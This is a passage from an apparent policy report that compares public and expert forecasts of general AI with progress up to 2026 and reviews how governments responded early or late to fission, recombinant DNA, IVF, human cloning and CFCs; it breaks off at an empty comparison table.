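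They also tested whether a warning could change people's minds. Some respondents read a short article in which Stephen Hawking called for AI to serve all of humanity instead of destroying civilisation. The article had no measurable effect on whether they wanted the United States to invest more in military AI or to cooperate with China. One article is a weak test, but the result would have given politicians little reason to expect that repeating the warnings of 2014 would win them support.

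By the autumn of 2026 the public's wishes had become more specific. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64 per cent thought so. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, added that eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This answer is more informative than agreement with "careful management" in 2018, because the question included a drawback. More respondents were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33 per cent).

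Democrats and Republicans have also begun to differ on AI, which gives politicians a new reason to take an interest. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was much smaller on Pew's broader question, where 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

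Voters may also feel the effects of AI but call the problem something else. Someone who loses a job to a computer program may well tell Gallup that the country's most important problem is unemployment. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 49.2 per cent of Americans were afraid of AI replacing people at work. Ten years earlier, 28.9 per cent had feared that robots would do so.

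## The expectations of 2016 compared with ten years of progress

In Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's survey of June 2018, the typical American thought it slightly more likely than not that within ten years machines would do almost everything people do for a living. AI researchers had seen a 50% chance of a similar machine within 45 years, and the White House had written that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". By the end of 2026, people could check parts of these forecasts, but not yet the most important part.

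### What the researchers predicted

The expert survey that White House officials cited in 2016 was already a few years old. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 10 per cent chance of such a machine by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

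The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Seventy-two of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, where most participants think the field should aim for it directly. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Twenty-nine replied, and their median date for an even chance was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most, allowing several answers. Forty-eight per cent chose cognitive science. Fewer chose neural networks (40 per cent), faster hardware (37 per cent) or large data sets (36 per cent), which together produced most of the progress that followed. An official who had asked these experts where to look for early signs would have got poor advice.

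Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops, but the paper came out seven months after the White House report. Its definition was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines had to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

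Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10 per cent after nine years, in 2025, and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061.

These dates are uncertain because the answers varied with the wording of the question and the background of the respondents. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Although the two questions are nearly equivalent, the average date for an even chance was 2138, 77 years later than for every task. Perhaps "every task" made people think of laboratory tests and "every occupation" made them think of plumbers and judges. Respondents with a first degree from Asia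 gave an even chance within 30 years, and those with one from North America within 74, so an American official who consulted researchers at home would have heard mostly from the more sceptical group.

### How the public's dates compared

In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe reported that the median American gave a 54 per cent chance of such intelligence by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. To compare these forecasts with the researchers', they averaged the public's answers as Grace and colleagues had, and found an even chance by 2026.

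| Who answered | What machines had to do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| Researchers, 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2061 |
| Smaller group of researchers, 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2036 | 2138 |
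| US public, 2018 (GovAI) | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | no figure | 2026 |

Some of the 35-year gap between the public's and the researchers' forecasts must come from the easier definition used for the public. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that it explained much, because an earlier pilot survey with different wording had also produced early dates. But the pilot asked about systems with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is also an easier standard. A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh is better evidence that the public expected such machines sooner. The median expert gave an even chance of having them by 2061, while the median among non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI, was 2039.

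At the end of 2026 machines still fell short of doing almost all economically relevant tasks, if only because so many of those tasks are physical. The public's forecast may yet prove closer than the researchers', but that would not mean the public knew more. In the same survey, most people did not realise that Google Search used AI, and half put the chance for 2028 between 30 and 70 per cent, as people tend to do when they have little idea. An official in 2018 therefore had good reason to prefer the researchers' dates.

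### Seven tasks, ten years on

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about 32 individual tasks, and the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing each of 20 of them within ten years. These forecasts are easier to check, though the evidence is better for some tasks than for others.

Games are the simplest case. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up survey, cites papers on a program that beat professionals at multiplayer poker in 2019 and on Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on the standard set of Atari video games in 2020.

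In the programming task, a system would see a definition of a sorted list and examples of quicksort (a standard sorting method) at work, and would then have to write the Python code. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex could write short Python functions from a description. But Codex had learned from a huge quantity of public code that included many copies of quicksort, so it could write from memory the code that a system was meant to work out from the definition and examples.

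The essay task in the 2016 survey required a machine to write an essay that would earn high grades in a high-school history class. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a middling mark to an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Patrick Levermore, who wrote the study, thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, would pass.

Two of the tasks were in mathematics. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, and the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing so by 2050. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school pupils. The other task was to routinely think of and prove theorems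 good enough for the top journals. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in September 2026. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematicians had posed those problems, so AI's ability to think of new theorems remains unproven.

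| Task | Even chance by, as forecast in 2016 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late | Robot demonstrations |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, against professionals outside the tournament | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | About 2021 | OpenAI's Codex |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
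| Write a high-school essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | Levermore (2023) |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | 2025, gold-medal score in a comparable contest | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Do publishable research in mathematics | 2059 | 2026, on problems that people had posed | Todd |

In 2016 the researchers expected laundry to be among the first tasks on their list that AI could do, and mathematical research among the last. By 2022, no company had publicly shown a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee. Late in 2024 the American firm Physical Intelligence showed one that emptied a dryer and folded the contents, but it worked more slowly than a person.

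This reversal probably came from a difference in the available training data. Books, code and worked proofs exist in enormous quantities, and a computer can check many answers in mathematics, so a system can practise without human feedback. Nobody had a comparable record of physical tasks such as folding shirts. Researchers already knew in 2016 that robots lacked data, but few foresaw how capable a system could become by learning from text.

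Seven tasks picked out by someone who knows the results are a poor basis for grading anybody. Levermore gave the forecasts a fairer test in March 2023 by scoring the researchers' answers on the narrow tasks. He judged that they had expected machines to do nine of the tasks by then, and that machines had done ten. He also worked out a Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts that come as probabilities:

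1. Write down the probability the forecasters gave that a task would be done by the date of the check, say 0.7.
2. Count the result as 1 if it was done and 0 if it was not.
3. Subtract one from the other and square the difference. If the task was done, this gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If it was not, it gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
4. Average the results for all the tasks.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good, though it is only a little better than answering 50 per cent every time. Levermore also found that they would have done worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.26) or sooner (0.29), so as of early 2023 they had no clear bias towards caution or excitement.

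The large error in mathematics came later, when researchers had much more evidence. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes that survey as the largest of its kind at the time. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a Millennium-type problem until about 2054. Twenty-one months after the survey, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one.

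### The signs that researchers told the White House to watch for

During the White House review of 2016, officials had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. Their answers, which MIRI reproduced from the report, were of three kinds:

- **Broader tasks.** Narrow systems would gradually take on wider and less structured work. The example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
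- **One method for many domains.** Researchers would find a single method for problems that had each needed a different one.
- **Transfer learning.** A system would apply what it had learned from one task to new ones.

Transfer learning came first, at least for language. In October 2018 Google researchers described BERT, a neural network they had trained to guess missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. To guess well, it had to learn a good deal about grammar and meaning. Other engineers could then add one small layer to the network, train it on a modest number of examples of another task, such as answering questions about a passage, and beat programs built specially for that task. By 2016 engineers were already reusing trained networks this way for images, but it had worked much less well for language.

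OpenAI's GPT-3 went further in 2020. When users typed in a few examples of a task, such as translation or arithmetic, the model could often continue the pattern without extra training.

A single method for many domains arrived in stages. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, a neural network design, as a way to translate text. Within four years researchers were also using transformers for images and for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had long had their own methods. In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato did few of these things very well, but it covered many domains with one method, which researchers had told the White House to look for.

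Progress towards broader tasks has been uneven. Systems that work through text and code now handle a very wide range of loosely specified jobs, as the public could see when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. But no company is known to have built the White House's own example, a housecleaning robot as capable as a person.

An attentive official with help from a specialist could therefore have noticed something in late 2018. By the middle of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the evidence was plain enough to justify a memo to a minister.

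The official might still have hesitated, because researchers' forecasts had hardly changed. The White House report had recommended surveying experts repeatedly to track progress. The average date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the next one, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A separate survey, carried out in 2019 but not published until 2022, gave 2060. The date jumped to 2047 only in 2023, after ChatGPT, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports. A government that relied on surveys of researchers would therefore have been warned later than the public. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025 (*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025)).

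The signs were also weaker because they came from researchers with different theories about how general AI would be reached. Someone who expected AI to become general by gradually taking on more tasks had no reason to be impressed by BERT. An official who noticed all three developments could have told ministers that AI was becoming more general, which was important news, but could not have told them when general AI would arrive.

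### Whether "at least decades" was wrong

In their covering letter to the White House report, John Holdren and Megan Smith called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, that is, by 2036. No list of tasks that machines have learned to do can refute that forecast. That date is still ten years away, and well-informed people disagree about what will happen before then.

The most distant dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined general AI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent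 chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. By this estimate, Holdren and Smith's forecast will probably prove correct, although "very unlikely" was a little too strong.

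Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects a less demanding milestone much sooner. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. This is much less demanding than beating nine professionals out of ten in every office job, so Legg and the panel could in principle both be right, with minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and the panel's version in the 2040s.

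Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks within two to three years. That level of ability is close to what the White House meant. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI will probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows it down. If either forecast is right, the White House was wrong by many years.

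Recent results favour the shorter dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a measure from the research organisation METR: the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours. Todd checked a range of forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. The panel gave its dates in April and May, before the mathematical breakthroughs of the autumn.

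There are also reasons for caution. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and four had failed, including one by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts a very rapid takeoff, and two of its writers moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026 (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026)). Todd notes that forecasters who expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now were right, so high test scores do not translate directly into machines that do whole jobs.

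Nobody can yet know whether the White House forecast was right. It looks reasonable if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right and badly mistaken if DeepMind's founders are, and an official in 2026 has to plan without knowing which.

### What a 10 per cent chance was worth

The two expert surveys gave 2022 and 2025 as the years by which there was a 10 per cent chance of machines that met their definitions, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave British MPs a similar figure for the 2020s. No such machines existed by either year. An event with a 10 per cent chance fails to happen nine times out of ten, so this does not make the forecasts bad.

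Preparing could also have been right. Suppose a government could spend £20 million a year for ten years, or £200 million in all, on expert staff, monitoring and emergency plans. Suppose also that general AI would do £50 billion of damage to an unprepared country through accidents and misuse, and that the preparations would prevent a tenth of it, or £5 billion.

| Chance that general AI arrives within the ten years | Average damage prevented | Cost of preparing |
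|---|---|---|
| 1% | £50 million | £200 million |
| 4% | £200 million | £200 million |
| 10% | £500 million | £200 million |
| 50% | £2.5 billion | £200 million |

These amounts are invented, and different ones would move the break-even point, but the calculation does not use the most likely date. A minister who was sure that 2061 was the most likely date for general AI should still have paid for the preparations if the minister also accepted a 10 per cent chance of its coming much earlier. Refusing would have been justified only if the minister believed that chance was below 4 per cent.

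The researchers expected advanced AI to arrive late, but many supported preparing for it. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less. The median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent chance of arrival by 2025 gives roughly a 1 in 200 chance that the machines would arrive within nine years and eventually lead to catastrophe, and governments spend money on less likely disasters.

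A sceptical treasury official could have objected that the 10 per cent was a guess rather than a measurement, and that treating guesses as probabilities could justify spending on almost any imagined danger. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts on AI have no track record at predicting general AI, since it has never arrived. The objection is fair against a large programme but weaker against a small one. To reject a small programme, the official would have had to be confident that the true figure was very low, and the same lack of a track record made that confidence hard to justify.

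The preparations would also have had to suit a technology whose form nobody knew. In 2016 it would have been easy to spend the £200 million on experts in household robots. Hiring staff who could follow the whole field and securing a legal right to information from companies would have been safer than writing rules for a particular machine.

Politics was a greater obstacle. Nine times out of ten, the minister who paid for all this would have had no results to point to in 2026, and an auditor would have called the spending a waste.

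### The problem of hindsight

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, was one of many papers about translation at the time. People tend to think an outcome was foreseeable once they know it, and in 2026 it is easy to pick out the transformer, BERT and GPT-3 as steps towards current AI.

Some bold predictions of the time also turned out to be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. A health minister who had followed his advice would have left hospitals short of radiologists. Officials had to choose among experts without knowing which would prove right, so it was sensible to be cautious about dramatic claims.

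The survey of December 2024 is another reason not to judge the officials of 2016 harshly. Well over a thousand AI researchers were 28 years out in predicting an event less than two years away, so nobody can reasonably blame a civil servant for failing to foresee it ten years ahead. Forecasters disagreed just as widely in 2025, when a quarter of the experts on one panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 per cent or more and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

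Officials could, however, have known how uncertain the experts were. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave advanced AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The White House had the survey, but its officials quoted the 2040 date and left out the 2022 one, which was only six years away and more useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

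In October 2016, most AI researchers agreed with officials who believed advanced AI was "at least decades" away. By the summer of 2020, after GPT-3, officials had less excuse for not revisiting the question. But an official who consulted Grace and colleagues' survey that summer would still have found 2061 given as the date.

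## Earlier technologies on which governments acted early or late

The history of AI policy alone cannot show whether a technology's image determines how soon governments act, because officials in Washington, London and Brussels had seen much the same films, read much the same experts and ended up with similar beliefs. Older technologies varied more in their public image. Atomic bombs, test-tube babies and human clones all appeared in fiction before anyone could make them, while CFCs, the chemicals once used in spray cans and refrigerators, seem to have held little interest for novelists.

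Three explanations compete:

- A vivid fear speeds action, because officials and voters already know what they are afraid of.
- An image from fiction slows action, because it makes a warning easy to dismiss.
- The image matters less than the cost of acting, the availability of substitutes and the degree of agreement among experts.

### Nuclear fission

In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces four decades of such speculation by scientists, novelists and reporters.

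On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Newspapers and journals soon dropped the qualification. *Nature*'s *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) called such expectations "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, had the subheading "A theory exploded".

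The figures supported Rutherford. Physicists could split a lithium atom by firing protons at it, and each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for particles). But only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. Even if each proton carried just 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenters put in more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out, and no likely improvement in their machines would close that gap. Rutherford was right about the known method, but he failed to foresee a new one, as did the Go experts who predicted that a champion program would arrive ten years later than it did.

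Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. Soon afterwards it occurred to him that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. Such a chain reaction would need no machine to keep supplying particles. Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before, and he later said he knew from it what a chain reaction would mean. The physicists he told about the idea were not enthusiastic.

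Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty. Katja Grace, who later led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, studied his efforts as a possible model for people worried about AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she could not tell whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to alert the military, but it did neither.

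In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, the process now called fission. On 22 April 1939 a French team published evidence that each split released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, although the physicist Leo Szilard had asked them to keep such results secret. The British and German governments acted within a week. On 24 April two German chemists wrote to their War Office about nuclear explosives. On 26 April a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. On 29 April German officials held a conference on uranium, and the physicist in charge banned exports of uranium compounds.

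The physicist Enrico Fermi had already spoken to the US Navy in March, and it offered $1,500 for research, mainly because it wanted submarines that could stay under water. Szilard then drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. It warned that a single bomb might destroy a whole port. The economist Alexander Sachs did not discuss the letter with Roosevelt until 11 October, according to the Department of Energy (2010), and Szilard's circle took the delay to mean that the president was not worried. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the military gave it $6,000 early in 1940.

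*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes an American programme stuck for three years in a badly run committee with few resources. The British sent their more advanced findings, but the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed them away without showing them to his scientists. In January 1942, the month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt tentatively approved building a bomb, according to the Department of Energy. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the project's last three years as in its first three.

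The famous letter therefore led quickly to a first step, but not to much more. Grace doubted that the resulting committee caused the later acceleration at all. Many physicists had discussed a bomb openly in 1939, but Badash and colleagues found that they thought it too distant to examine its consequences carefully. They supposed that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. Obama later left general AI to future generations for similar reasons.

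These governments wanted the bomb, or feared that an enemy would get it first, and were not trying to restrain the technology. Congress did not pass a law to control atomic energy until 1946. Fiction about atomic bombs also does little to explain the differences between countries, because it was available in all of them. When war broke out, only Germany had a military office devoted to fission.

### Recombinant DNA

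In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Much of the public already associated genetics with the manufacture of people. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) shows that scientists had encouraged this association. In 1959 Hermann Muller, a Nobel prizewinner, suggested that society would gain from multiple copies of people as able as Einstein or Lincoln. Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* had also made the fear of escaped germs familiar.

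The alarm that led to action was about a single laboratory's plan. Paul Berg's group at Stanford intended to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Some of the work might put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that in Sicily that summer, Berg and about eighty colleagues argued over beer until midnight about the hazards of genetic engineering. Berg agreed to postpone the work because he couldn't be certain that his own staff were safe.

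Other laboratories went ahead, and in 1973 one group gave *E. coli* new genes for resistance to an antibiotic. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the risks. *Trust in Science* lists two kinds: putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and joining such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. Many scientists protested, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

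About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under strict conditions. Their main principle, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains, was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For each type of experiment, they set two requirements:

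- Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.
- Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm its safety by feeding it to animals.

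A scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose NIH money, which paid for most of the research, so the rules had force without a new law. Congress debated several bills and passed none, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted its own ordinance in 1977. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, recalled half a decade of hearings, bills and attempts to stop the research in court. Regulators relaxed the rules as experience showed that the dangers were small.

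Two appeals in 1971 had been more dramatic but achieved much less. Macfarlane Burnet, another Nobel prizewinner, called for a worldwide halt to all genetic experiments on microbes that might cause disease, and warned of accidental genocide. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, told a congressional panel that human cloning might be close and was too important to leave to scientists. Berg's group asked only for a pause of some months in a few experiments, in a field small enough for its leaders to know one another.

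According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale argued at a 1973 meeting that safety measures would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer, and that scientists should accept some risk. The organisers of Asilomar kept its agenda narrow. Just before the conference, a member of the public asked Berg whether laboratories might soon be producing human beings, and Berg replied, "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference". The narrow agenda helped the scientists agree, but it meant they set no rule on producing human beings in laboratories, which was the public's main fear.

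### IVF in Britain

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in the womb. Its public image came largely from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state grows children in bottles. In 1969 Robert Edwards and his colleagues in Britain reported that they had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory. In 1971 the Medical Research Council, which funds research with public money, refused to support Edwards and the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, partly on ethical grounds. They continued with private money, and Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born on 25 July 1978.

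The government waited another four years before it set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. By then IVF was spreading, and few people wanted to take it away from infertile couples. The dispute had moved to the leftover embryos. Researchers wanted to study them to improve the treatment and understand inherited disease, but opponents considered this the killing of human beings.

In 1984, Warnock's committee recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory. At about that age, a line called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer divide into twins. Laboratories could follow the rule and inspectors could check it, although nobody could prove that an embryo began to matter morally at that point, and some members objected to any embryo research.

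Parliament banned commercial surrogacy in 1985 but took five more years to legislate on IVF itself. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have prohibited embryo research, and the bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists then campaigned by describing the diseases they hoped to prevent, and doctors set up a voluntary licensing body to show that they could follow rules. In April 1990 MPs backed research by a large majority, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

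Nick Jennings recommended Warnock's inquiry to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee as a model for AI. He contrasted it with genetically modified crops, on which he thought officials had consulted the public too late. Warnock's success is a better argument for careful public inquiry than for early action, because her committee first met four years after Louise Brown's birth and could study a treatment that already worked.

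### Human cloning after Dolly

Few technologies have seemed more frightening than human cloning. In 1971 the bioethicist Leon Kass asked readers of *Science* to imagine America's response to 10,000 copies of Mao Zedong. In 1977, as Brandt describes, protesters took over the stage at a scientific meeting in Washington and chanted "We shall not be cloned", although the meeting was about recombinant DNA.

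Most specialists were much less worried. Researchers had cloned frogs from embryo cells in the 1950s, but mammals proved far harder. In 1984 the embryologists James McGrath and Davor Solter concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was biologically impossible.

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult. They had taken a cell from a ewe's udder and fused it with an unfertilised egg whose nucleus they had removed. They did this 277 times and got one lamb.

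President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission for a report on 24 February 1997, the day after news broke of Dolly, the cloned sheep, and he barred federal money for human cloning on 4 March. Nobody had cloned a person or was known to be close to doing so, which made this early action in the strict sense. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in January 1998.

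Laws against human cloning took longer. Britain appeared to have one already, because its 1990 Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. But the Roslin team had replaced the nucleus of an egg, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made this way. Parliament passed a new ban within three weeks. The drafters of the 1990 Act had foreseen human cloning but described the wrong technique. Similarly, in 2021 the European Commission foresaw risky AI but described systems with a single purpose.

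Congress has never passed a ban on human cloning. Almost all its members opposed the birth of a cloned child, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be able to clone embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to prohibit both, but the Senate did not agree. Members who wanted to protect the research would not accept a ban that included it, and many who opposed the research would not accept a ban that allowed it to continue.

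### CFCs and the ozone layer

Before 1974 chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had an excellent reputation. Unlike some of the gases they replaced in refrigerators, they were not flammable or poisonous. Manufacturers also used them to propel deodorant and hairspray.

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The stability that made CFCs safe at ground level also let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy an ozone molecule, return to its original form after a further reaction, and repeat the process many thousands of times. Because ozone blocks ultraviolet light, its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

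Critics had no famous film to invoke, but the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), reportedly called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone "a science fiction tale." The industry also had the more serious argument that Molina and Rowland had worked from laboratory measurements and calculations, and that nobody had yet observed the ozone loss.

American officials set up a task force early in 1975, and that June Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the federal government prohibited CFCs in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules. This was easy to do because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump, and many customers had already switched to roll-on deodorants.

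CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, because the substitutes were worse or did not yet exist, and progress slowed for almost a decade. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted deep international cuts. In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third. The public could now picture the damage as an "ozone hole". In 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits and said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

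In the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It is uncertain whether the Antarctic ozone hole led to the agreement, as is often claimed. Researchers had not yet proved that CFCs had caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks had deliberately not relied on it. The hole probably still increased the pressure on politicians. Governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate these CFCs, after the evidence had become much stronger and when substitutes were being developed.

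### How long each government took

The table counts from the discovery, birth or warning that started each official response.

| Technology | Image beforehand | Who raised the alarm | Starting event | First official step | First binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
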